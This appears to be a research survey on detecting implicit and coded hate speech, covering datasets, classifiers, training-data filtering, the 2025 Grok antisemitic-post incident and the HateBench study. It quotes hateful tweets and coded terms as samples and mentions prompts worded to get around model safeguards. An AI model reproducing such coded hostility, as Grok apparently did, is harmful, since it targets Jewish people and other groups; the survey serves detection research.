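4. Three trained research assistants sorted the implicit hate into six kinds. They removed tweets that they considered harmless, which left 4,153 of the original 4,909.
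5. After adding more examples of the rarer kinds, the team had two annotators write down whom each tweet targeted and what it implied.

The table shows the final numbers of tweets and how often the best classifier mistook each kind for harmless text.

| Kind of implicit hate | Published example | Tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,538 | 29.6% |
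| Incitement | Praise for "white brotherhood" | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | A rhetorical question about Black people killing one another in Chicago | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | The sentence about the best places to live | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 666 | 5.5% |

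A classifier from 2021 missed surprisingly little irony, probably because of how ElSherief and colleagues found extra examples. Their research assistants had originally identified only 134 ironic tweets and 57 threats, so the team used a preliminary classifier to pick likely candidates and borrowed posts from two other datasets. They warn that tweets found by one classifier may be easier for another to recognise. The three kinds of hostility for which they added examples this way had the lowest miss rates.

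Some labels also depend on who was speaking. The researchers read the Disney tweet as an attack on non-white workers because it came from an account linked to a hate group. The same tweet from another account could be a complaint about visa policy. The classifier received only the text, so it could not distinguish the two.

### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to avoid a bias that Google had found in its own training data, where the names of minority groups appeared mostly in abuse. SBIC, one of the datasets in the audit of commercial services, has the same bias. Over 93% of its mentions of Jewish people are in toxic posts.

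The team therefore had GPT-3 write equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences about each of 13 groups. They gave it either toxic or harmless examples about one group, and it wrote similar sentences. For a small part of the dataset, they also used a classifier to steer GPT-3 towards sentences that were hard to classify. The full dataset has 274,186 statements, and 98.2% of them contain no slurs or profanity.

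Nobody read most of the sentences in ToxiGen. A sentence is labeled "toxic" if the samples in its prompt were toxic. When people rated sentences that GPT-3 had written without the steering, they agreed with 95.2% of the "harmless" labels but only 67.7% of the "toxic" ones. Researchers who use ToxiGen to test a detector therefore usually rely on the smaller part that people have rated. Even there, raters often disagreed, and all three gave the same verdict on only 55% of the 792 sentences in the original test set.

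### Why a detector trained on one dataset fails on another

Hartvigsen and colleagues took HateBERT, a small language model already adapted to abusive Reddit posts, trained it on ToxiGen, and tested it on four datasets. The table shows how often it scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test data | Before training on ToxiGen | After |
|---|---|---|
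| ToxiGen, rated by people | 57% | 96% |
| SBIC | 60% | 71% |
| Latent Hatred | 60% | 67% |
| DynaHate, written to fool a classifier | 47% | 66% |

Training improved results on every dataset, but by 39 points on ToxiGen and only seven on Latent Hatred. A team that looked only at the ToxiGen result would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

The experiment does not separate the causes, but several are likely. GPT-3's short, tidy sentences do not look much like tweets from extremist accounts. The labels also mean different things, since one set comes from the prompts and the other from a majority vote of crowd workers.

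Models can also learn shortcuts specific to each dataset. ElSherief and colleagues point out that 31% of SBIC's posts are questions leading up to a mean joke, so a model trained on SBIC could learn that riddles are hateful, a shortcut that would fail on Latent Hatred.

The harmless examples in a detector's training data also affect what it flags. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Go To Extremes* that ToxiGen's harmless sentences tend to mention a minority or a sensitive topic, but not both, such as one about Muslims migrating to the United States in the 19th century. Harmless posts in Latent Hatred can mention both, as in a news headline about vandals attacking a Black woman's home. A detector that has never seen such headlines labelled harmless is likely to flag them.

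### Learning from labels and from implications

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. Researchers take a language model and train it further on labelled posts. The best classifier for Latent Hatred was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small Google model. Its F-score was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for Perspective. Adding facts from Wikidata about the people and things a tweet mentioned did not improve it.

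A label tells the model that a post is hateful but not why. Contrastive training can use the written implications as well. The program turns the post and several implications into vectors, then adjusts the model so that the post's vector moves closer to its own implication and away from the others. A common version minimises this quantity:

loss = −log(e^(s/t) ÷ sum of e^(s′/t) over all the implications)

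Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the post and its own implication, *s′* is its similarity to each implication in turn, and *t* is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates them. Suppose *t* is 0.1, and the post about voting has a similarity of 0.5 to its own implication, "women have nothing left to complain about", and similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 to two unrelated ones. The fraction is 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01. A new post that relies on the same premise should then end up near the first, even if the two share no words.

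Another method uses a large language model to turn each post into a vector, called an embedding, as in EarShot, and trains a small classifier to recognize the vectors of hateful posts. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) applies this method to models such as NV-Embed. The classifier and the label disagreed on one post from Latent Hatred, in which the writer complains that Italy has blocked the white supremacist forum Stormfront and arrested "patriots" for posting there. The post reveals the writer's sympathies but attacks no group, so either answer is defensible. Wei and colleagues also tried embeddings. In one version, they combined a sentence with each of their six descriptions of rhetorical devices and averaged the resulting vectors.

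### Sorting posts by the information they lack

Wang and colleagues argue that detectors waste effort by treating every post alike. Their system, FAID, first uses a small model to sort posts into three categories:

- **Shallow** posts make their meaning clear on the surface, as in "He only got the job because he is black." The same kind of small model judges them.
- **Targeted** posts hint at a person, place or event, as in "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in." A large language model explains the references without judging them, and a small model then reads the post and the explanation together.
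- **Context-dependent** posts are ambiguous without a situation, like the one about the "brave" outfit. A large model guesses the situation by following a written playbook. Four model roles wrote the playbook by working through ten training posts: one answered, one criticised the reasoning, one merged the suggested changes, and one rejected changes that fitted only a single post.

The table compares F-scores, out of 100, on two English and two Chinese datasets. ConPrompt uses contrastive training. AmpleHate is a small model that looks for links between a post's target and its context. DuPL has language models argue about possible hateful elements.

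| Method | SBIC | Latent Hatred | State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | ProsCons (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, fine-tuned | 68.0 | 63.4 | 56.6 | 65.3 |
| ConPrompt | 66.1 | 58.5 | 61.7 | 87.4 |
| AmpleHate | 75.6 | 69.7 | 81.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 79.5 |
| DuPL | 81.3 | 74.0 | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| FAID | 82.4 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 91.4 |

FAID came first on two of the four datasets. Contrastive training did not consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning, although the small models were trained on at most 800 labelled posts. In 2021, ElSherief and colleagues' BERT, trained on far more labels, scored about as well on Latent Hatred as FAID does here. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different selections of posts, but it suggests that a model trained on a few thousand good labels can still perform about as well as an elaborate system.

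FAID's clearest advantage is speed. It took 1.84 seconds per post on SBIC, compared with 6.40 for DuPL, because it called a large model 0.7 times per post on average instead of 2.47 times. FAID gives up some accuracy for this speed. When Wang and colleagues sent the shallow posts to the large model with the playbook instead of the small one, accuracy on those posts rose from 81.6% to 88.8% on SBIC and from 63.7% to 71.0% on Latent Hatred. Either many of these posts are harder than they look, or the small model is worse at judging them.

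The playbook was worth using on context-dependent posts, where its accuracy on SBIC was 80.9%, compared with 66.2% for the small model. The scores for targeted posts are harder to interpret because the small model had trained on the test posts, using its own guesses as labels. A site could train a model this way to classify a backlog of posts, but not to classify a new post as it arrives.

### Looking up the background

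Retrieval gives a model relevant text to read with the post. In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,344 English posts, all implicitly misogynistic. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and three sources of background: Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, and two books on misogyny and anti-feminism.

A good source can help the model explain what a comment implies. In 2023 Giulia Cecchettin, an Italian student, was murdered by her former boyfriend, and her sister Elena spoke publicly about violence against women. Under a post suggesting Elena as woman of the year, someone wrote that silence is dignified. Without background information, the model interpreted this as a claim that the media exploit women to attract an audience. When given Wikipedia text about the case, it produced the intended meaning, that women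 who speak publicly about their suffering are undignified.

The effect on detection was mixed. The table shows the percentage of misogynistic posts that the model recognised. For the Italian comments, the retrieval prompts were in Italian and also included the news story's headline.

| What the model read | Italian comments | English posts |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 83.8 | 96.6 |
| The post and the headline | 86.5 | – |
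| With Wikipedia | 88.1 | 96.2 |
| With slang dictionary | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| With books | 92.3 | 72.3 |

In Italian, each source helped. In English, the books made the model miss about a quarter of the posts it would otherwise have caught. Many of the English posts were crude jokes that needed no explanation, and an irrelevant passage of feminist theory may have distracted a small model.

Some of the Italian gain may not come from the retrieved facts. The slang dictionary had an entry for only 9.7% of the comments, or about 109, yet it raised recall by 5.1 points. If the figures cover all 1,120 comments, that is about 57 extra detections. The new prompt may have made the model more likely to answer yes, and because every comment was misogynistic, the test could not reveal false alarms. The headline was easier to supply as context, and with English prompts it raised recall on the Italian comments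 from 77.1% to 89.1%.

Retrieval helped more with the explanations. Two of the researchers compared explanations for 100 posts in each language without knowing which system had produced them. When an explanation based on the books was available, they preferred it 41% of the time in Italian and 54% in English, compared with 22% and 46% for explanations without retrieval. Better explanations would help a moderator who has to justify a removal, even if the number of detections stayed the same.

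Metaphor is still difficult for language models. Crescenzi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zeng and others in which models had trouble with metaphorical hate speech. In the Italian explanations that Crescenzi's team analysed, retrieval corrected nine wrong inferences but only one error involving figurative language.

### A moderator that consults a second model

Gajewska and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles. A "moderator" reads the post, gives a provisional answer and decides whether it needs advice. If it does, the program retrieves Wikipedia articles about the targeted group and uses them to create a "community agent", which comments from that group's point of view. The moderator then makes the final decision.

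They tested this on 100 ToxiGen sentences about each of six groups. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences that each version found.

| Group | One plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | With consultation | Consultation switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 64.0 |
| Asian people | 22.0 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| Jews | 35.0 | 46.0 | 75.0 | 47.0 |
| Muslims | 33.0 | 56.0 | 79.2 | 33.0 |
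| Women | 45.0 | 59.0 | 70.6 | 28.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 43.0 | 59.0 | 77.2 | 0 |
| Average | 42.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 | 35.2 |

Consultation raised the average from 35.2% to 75.0%, but this comparison exaggerates its value. With consultation switched off, the system found none of the hateful sentences about LGBTQ people, while the same model found 43% of them when asked one plain question. A moderator designed to ask for advice may flag too little on its own. Step-by-step reasoning is a fairer baseline. Consultation beat it by about 16 points with no more false alarms, though it brought no gain for sentences about Black people.

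The program also gave the moderator the group each sentence was about, but identifying that group is much of the task for a phrase like "since they moved in". The community agent is a language model that draws on Wikipedia, and it is a poor substitute for asking members of the group.

### Harmless mentions of a group

A detector that looks for unstated hostility can also flag harmless text. Zhang and colleagues tested Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen, using five styles of prompt. Mixtral and Llama 2 flagged too many harmless posts on Latent Hatred and SBIC, including the headline about the Black woman's home. GPT-3.5 was more balanced but leaned slightly towards missing hate.

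The size of the error follows from precision and recall:

posts flagged ÷ posts truly hateful = recall ÷ precision

On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt. A model with 90% recall and 50% precision would flag 180 posts for every 100 hateful ones. An F-score can hide this gap, and some of the best F-scores in the test came with a large one.

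Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models were less confident when they were wrong, since a site could then send only the doubtful cases to people. The best measure of confidence was the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. On ToxiGen, a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 89% to 96% of the time. On Latent Hatred, which contains the posts where moderators would most need this measure, the figure was only 64% to 67%.

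Some newer models still make this mistake. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 labelled far too many tweets as antisemitic. All eight models in the study sometimes mislabelled quotations, news reports and neutral opinions. Some flagged the proper name "Kiké" because it resembles a slur.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem in Gajewska and colleagues' test. When asked one plain question, it correctly labelled 97.7% of the harmless sentences as harmless but missed more than half of the hateful ones. The low rate of false alarms is only partly reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues' models also had less trouble with ToxiGen's harmless sentences. A better test would use headlines, quotations and counter-speech. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

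A model may also judge a sentence differently when only the group it mentions changes. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, put different groups into the same sentences and asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B how likely each version was to be implicit hate. On Latent Hatred, the variance of GPT-3.5's scores across groups averaged about 0.11 per sentence, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the scale.

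Ren and colleagues then used a second prompt, which reduced the variance to about 0.00007. But in this prompt they told the model to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other, and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to them in turn. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, so the result shows mainly that the model followed instructions. Equal scores are also not always right, because the sentence about the vote insults women by relying on a familiar prejudice, while the same words about men rely on none.

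### Whether a written policy helps

Human moderators work from written rules, so it seems natural to put those rules in the prompt, as researchers have done with definitions of individual code words. Patel and colleagues did this with the definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. They used 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, 17% of which annotators had labelled antisemitic under the same definition. Because the labels were based on that definition, including it in the prompt should have helped as much here as it could on any dataset.

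Adding the definition alone slightly lowered most models' scores or left them unchanged. Adding IHRA's examples of antisemitism helped most models but made two worse. A prompt with five reasoning steps worked better:

1. Break the post down to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
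4. Compare the post with the definition and examples.
5. Judge the author's attitude towards Jews.

With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 answers, Llama 3.1 70B had an F-score of 0.66, up from 0.57 with the policy alone. Flagging every tweet would score 0.29. On an earlier version of the dataset, Llama scored 0.73, slightly better than the 0.70 another team had reported for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on about 22,000 labelled examples.

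Patel and colleagues then left out one step at a time. The second, third and fifth steps helped most. Most models seemed to score higher without the fourth, which told them to apply the policy. Telling the models what to check before calling a post antisemitic apparently helped more than giving them a fuller explanation of antisemitism.

The scores also measure agreement with IHRA's contested definition of antisemitism. Critics object that its examples include calling the existence of Israel a racist endeavour, which they consider a political opinion. The definition's supporters reply that the text exempts criticism of Israel similar to that of any other country. A model's label for such a tweet could be marked wrong even though it matches a position that many people hold.

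*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, recognising reports of antisemitic incidents. It compared prompts with and without a short definition of antisemitism and descriptions of its types. The table shows the percentage of reports that each model classified as antisemitic.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with definitions | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama with definitions |
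|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus incidents, all antisemitic | 93.6 | 93.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Incidents across the US, all antisemitic | 97.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Invented harmless events | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 13.4 |

Definitions made GPT-4o miss more of the nationwide incidents and made the small Llama model raise more than eight times as many false alarms. If one report in 100 were antisemitic, the definitions would cut Llama's precision from about 39% to 7%. GPT-4o flagged none of the harmless events, but these were easy cases such as folk dance classes and Passover meals. A report of a heated but legitimate protest would be a harder test.

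Definitions were more useful when GPT-4o classified the type of antisemitism described in a report. With definitions, its average F-score rose from 0.56 to 0.67 for types based on speech and from 0.62 to 0.75 for historical stereotypes and conspiracy theories. Definitions did not help with physical acts such as assault and vandalism, where labelled examples worked better. A written policy may therefore be more useful for identifying which rule a post breaks than for finding the post.

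## Coded hostility in what language models learn and write

Many of the detectors described so far are language models. Developers often use an older toxicity classifier to choose what a model reads in training and to check what it writes afterwards. If that classifier scores coded hostility as harmless, the mistake could affect a model three times:

1. Developers score the training text and remove whatever is above a cut-off. Coded hostility scores low, so it stays in.
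2. They train the model further and reward it for text with a low toxicity score. A hostile idea in polite words earns the reward.
3. They grade the finished model with the same classifier, which gives its coded hostility a low score again.

Developers and researchers have used Perspective for the first and third steps. The second step is closer to conjecture, and nobody appears to have traced a dogwhistle through all three.

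### How researchers used Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers and sorted them by hand according to how each used Perspective. In 83 papers, researchers tested it as a detector or compared it with other detectors. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. Google and DeepMind are among the developers that have reported filtering with it.

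The survey describes a loop in research on reducing toxicity, in which researchers used scores from the Perspective classifier to label examples, trained models on those labels, and then evaluated the models with Perspective. A model that had learned the classifier's mistakes would not be penalized for them. Hartmann and colleagues call their evidence for the loop qualitative, and they have not measured how much the loop amplifies errors.

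The survey does not document the second step, where the score serves as a reward. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related practice in which some researchers write Perspective's score into the training text, for example "toxicity: 0.1" beside a sentence, and later prompt the finished model with "toxicity: 0". If Perspective gives a coded insult a low score, this method would show the model the insult as an example of clean writing.

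The amount of coded hostility that passes a filter depends on the cut-off. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, note that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.5 or more. They set much lower cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. In Mihaljević and Steffen's test, every median score for encoded antisemitism was above 0.2, so even the highest of these cut-offs would have removed at least half of those posts. A strict filter may therefore catch more coded hostility than the three-step story suggests, but it also removes harmless text that the classifier cannot confidently rate as non-toxic. Some hostile statements could still pass, such as the low-scoring example of Holocaust denial.

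Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit its documentation did not mention. Unless developers split a long document into pieces, hostility after that point had no effect on the document's score.

Jigsaw retrains Perspective without announcing it, which makes the chain harder to trace. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues did the rescoring mentioned earlier in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text, and found that the average score had fallen by 34% since 2020. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the rescoring also changed the order of 37 models in a widely used ranking. A model graded in 2023 could therefore look safer than one graded in 2020 without being any less hostile. The filter and the final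 grade may also have come from different versions of Perspective, with different blind spots.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets before the service closes. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the release to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same posts, but not to score text that a new model writes.

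### What a model loses when developers filter its training text

Removing hostile text from the training data may also make a model worse at recognising it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models of 1.5 billion parameters. They removed documents that Perspective scored above various cut-offs, trained a model on what was left, and then trained it further to identify toxic text. The table gives results for the Pile, a large text collection. The last two columns show the change from the unfiltered model. DynaHate is the dataset that people wrote to fool a classifier.

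| Cut-off | Text kept | ToxiGen score | DynaHate score (round 3) | Identifying toxicity, average | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.8 | 88.7 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | 90.8 | 86.4 | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| 0.7 | 90.8% | 90.9 | 87.4 | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 90.4 | 86.0 | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | 89.9 | 85.3 | −2.7% | −31.1% |

The strictest filter reduced the model's toxic writing by nearly a third and its ability to identify toxicity by less than 3%, a trade-off many developers would accept. The loss on ToxiGen, whose hostility is mostly implicit, was 0.9 points, so the result is weak evidence that filtering makes a model worse at recognising implicit hostility. However, every model had further training on labelled toxic text before the test, which may have restored some of the ability lost to filtering.

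Having less text probably doesn't fully explain the loss. A different filter, for low-quality writing, improved toxicity identification even though it discarded more than half of another collection, C4. When Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic documents from C4 instead of the most toxic, identification improved by 1.4% but toxic writing rose by 15.6%.

Li and colleagues argue that developers should consider leaving some toxic text in training data. They trained versions of a small open model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, up to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at identifying toxic sentences in ToxiGen. They also generally wrote more toxic text, but the researchers found this easier to correct.

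One of their corrections was steering, in which researchers find patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shift that activity away from the toxic pattern while the model writes. Another correction, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a model trained without 4chan data and one trained with 10% 4chan data, the proportion that worked best with steering.

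| Correction | ToxiGen prompts: no 4chan | ToxiGen prompts: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

After every correction, the model trained with 4chan data scored as less toxic than the model trained without it. But strong steering made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the weaker setting may be more practical.

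Perspective supplied all these scores, so the experiment cannot rule out that a model switched from open abuse to polite contempt, which would also have lowered its score. Li and colleagues also did not test code words. Operation Google began on 4chan, so a model trained on the site's posts might well learn that "Skype" can mean Jews, while a model trained without such posts would have to learn it from other text. This is a reasonable guess, but neither study tested it.

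Filtering can also remove the speech of the people it is meant to protect. Perspective too often flags African American English, writing about LGBTQ people, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on the filtered text will understand these communities less well. A detector built on such a model could be worse at distinguishing hostile uses of a term from friendly ones.

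### What models write

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) found in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* that widely used classifiers missed most of the implicitly toxic text that language models wrote. Training classifiers on examples that people had labelled made them better at detecting it, so the failure is at least partly due to a gap in the training examples, which developers can fill.

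Low toxicity scores for a model's output are difficult to interpret while the gap remains. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested a method called DExperts on the smallest version of GPT-2. DExperts uses two helper models, one trained on harmless comments (the expert) and one on toxic comments (the anti-expert). Each time GPT-2 is about to choose a word, the program adjusts the probabilities:

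new weight = GPT-2's probability × (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^1.5

Suppose GPT-2 gives an insult a probability of 10%, the expert gives it 2% and the anti-expert 8%. The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 0.25. Raising it to the power 1.5 gives 0.125, so the insult's weight falls to 1.25%. But if both models give "globalist" the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the word's weight does not change. Both were trained on comments that crowd workers rated for Jigsaw, so they may well treat a code the raters missed as an ordinary word.

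Perspective gave a toxicity score of at least 0.5 to 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations of ordinary sentence openings. With DExperts, no continuations of those openings scored that high, but 1.5% of continuations of ToxiGen openings did. Surana and colleagues conclude that the method works less well against implicit hostility. They may be right, but they did not test GPT-2 on ToxiGen without DExperts, so their results don't show how much hostility the method removed there. They also let the model write up to 30 word pieces after the ToxiGen openings, compared with 20 after the others, which gave it more opportunity to produce toxic text. The extra length probably also explains most of the rise in average running time from 2.0 to 3.2 seconds, which they attribute to the harder prompts. Without DExperts, GPT-2 took 0.2 seconds.

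The 1.5% is also a poor estimate of how much of the model's text was hateful. In the audit of commercial services, Perspective caught only a quarter of the hateful text in ToxiGen and also raised false alarms. At those error rates, it would flag 1.5% of the continuations if about 1.3% were hateful, and most of its flags would be false alarms. If it caught a quarter of the hateful text but raised no false alarms, about 6% would be hateful. Someone would have to read the continuations to find out which figure is closer.

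### Safer models in the HateBench test

Newer models often refuse to write hateful text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 study of hate speech written by language models. They asked nine models for positive, neutral and negative text about 34 groups, both plainly and in two wordings meant to get around the models' safeguards. Each model gave 1,836 answers. The table shows results for the four OpenAI models and the most hateful of the others.

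| Model | Hateful | Not hateful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

In the original study, GPT-4 wrote 312 hateful answers and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,079. The four older open models in the new test each wrote between 742 and 874. Safety therefore depends heavily on which model someone uses, and an old open model remains available after its developer releases a safer one.

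Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the answers. It agreed with people on 87.6% of a sample of 900, and it more often labelled harmless text as hateful (58 cases) than hateful text as harmless (19). There were no disagreements in the 100 answers checked from GPT-5-nano or the 100 from GPT-OSS, so the zeros are believable. A model can refuse an open request for hatred and still put a stereotype into an answer about crime or housing, but the test did not look for that. It also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

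Becker and colleagues also tested detectors on the original study's texts, which people had labelled. Perspective had an F-score of 0.93 for text by GPT-3.5 but only 0.61 for text by GPT-4. Part of this gap comes from the base rate, since 72% of GPT-3.5's texts were hateful and only 30% of GPT-4's, so the gap is not clear evidence that better models write subtler hate. Flagging everything would have scored 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for GPT-4. On posts by people, Perspective scored 0.48, so a good result on text from models is a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a forum.

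OpenAI's moderation service was the best detector on the new texts. Becker and colleagues suspect it did best because an OpenAI model also supplied the labels. If so, the circular grading that Hartmann and colleagues found with Perspective can occur with newer tools too.

### Grok and "every damn time"

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, repeated a coded expression in a public post. It was responding to a screenshot of a person it identified by the surname Steinberg. CBS News quotes the post, which accused the person of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." PolitiFact traces the accusation to remarks by a troll account. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) notes that "every damn time" is an antisemitic meme when used in response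 to a Jewish surname.

The three words are ordinary apart from a mild swear word, and only a reader who recognises the surname and knows the meme can tell whom they target. A human speaker could have denied the coded meaning, but when users asked about the phrase, Grok explained it as a nod to a meme about people with Jewish surnames in left-wing activism. Much of the hostility that day was not coded, since other posts praised Hitler.

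xAI apologised on Grok's account. Its statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, blamed an update to code outside the chatbot that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". Willison (2025) reproduces a further part of xAI's account. The company tested the chatbot's instructions and identified several lines as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering.

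Musk put more emphasis on the underlying model. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the chatbot's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts may be partly right. The lines that xAI identified do not mention Jews or surnames, so the instructions alone cannot have supplied the phrase. Grok may have learned it in training, as Musk's remark suggests, or copied it from users' posts, which the instruction to match their language would encourage.

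## Testing a detector and acting on its flags

A detector's test score is useful only if the test resembles the work the detector will do. A real platform will have new coded terms, innocent uses of listed words, and far more harmless posts than most tests contain.

### Building the test set

If a team divides its posts at random, some posts containing "cosmopolitan" will go into the training data and others into the test. A classifier can then score well by learning which phrases surround that word, and the score won't show whether it could recognise a different code. The team can prevent this by putting all posts with a given term, in any of its surface forms, into either the training data or the test.

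Sasse and colleagues kept the surface forms together this way in FETCH!, and Firoozfar and colleagues applied a similar rule to two simple classifiers that they compared with language models. They split the posts into five parts so that no search keyword appeared in more than one, then tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Both classifiers were right about 68% of the time. Calling every post innocent would have scored 55%, and GPT-5.4 with the list of methods scored 84.3%.

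A prompted model has no such training posts, but the test of unfamiliar codes should still exclude any term in its examples or glossary. Authors can cause the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that one person wrote most of the racist tweets in an early hate speech dataset, so a classifier could score well on it by learning that person's style.

The test posts should also be newer than the training data. Firoozfar and colleagues used posts from October 2025 to May 2026, so the models had probably not seen many of them. But a new post can contain an old code, and the researchers found many of these posts by searching for terms from earlier studies. A stricter test would use codes that people adopted only after the model's training ended.

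Testers should choose the innocent posts as carefully as the coded ones. The innocent posts should include literal uses of the same terms, counter-speech, uses by members of the targeted group, and a random sample of ordinary posts. Detectors make many of their mistakes on the first three kinds, which may be rare in a random sample. The random sample also has to be large. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one innocent post in 1,000, a tester needs to run it on about 3,000 innocent posts and get no false flags.

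There seems to be no standard way to check whether a model has already read the glossary, but testers could try several things:

- They can give the model the opening words of some entries and see whether it completes them word for word. If it does, it has seen the text. If it doesn't, it may still have learned what the terms mean.
- They can compare its scores on terms from the 2023 glossary with its scores on equally common terms that nobody had documented when its training ended. A large gap suggests that it relies on memory, although the newer codes may simply be harder.
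- They can invent a code and write posts with enough context for a reader to work it out. The model cannot have memorised the answer, but this tests only inference, which is no help with a code like "Skype".

### How many flags are right

Tests usually contain many coded posts, because otherwise there would be too few to measure recall. In Firoozfar and colleagues' English sample, 44.8% of the posts were coded. Suppose a detector catches 80% of coded posts and wrongly flags 13% of the others. These rates are invented, but they are close to Sonnet 4.6's results on that sample. Precision then depends on the base rate:

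precision = base rate × recall ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate)

The table shows the formula's results for 100,000 posts. In the last column, a second check of every flagged post keeps 60% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | 45% coded | 1 in 200 coded | 1 in 200 coded, with second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded posts | 45,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Coded posts flagged | 36,000 | 400 | 240 |
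| Innocent posts flagged | 7,150 | 12,935 | 129 |
| Flags that are right | 83% | 3% | 65% |
| Coded posts missed | 9,000 | 100 | 260 |

The second check makes the flags far more reliable, but the system now misses more than half of the coded posts. The check could be a person, a larger model given a definition of the term, or the same model run several times.

The example assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate on a real platform as in a test. A real platform has many posts about lunch or football that are easier to clear than the innocent posts in a test, so the actual false-flag rate might be lower than 13%. The example also assumes that the second check can catch the detector's mistakes. If both make the same errors on angry posts about bankers, the check might keep 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, which would leave about 1,290 of them and a precision of 16%.

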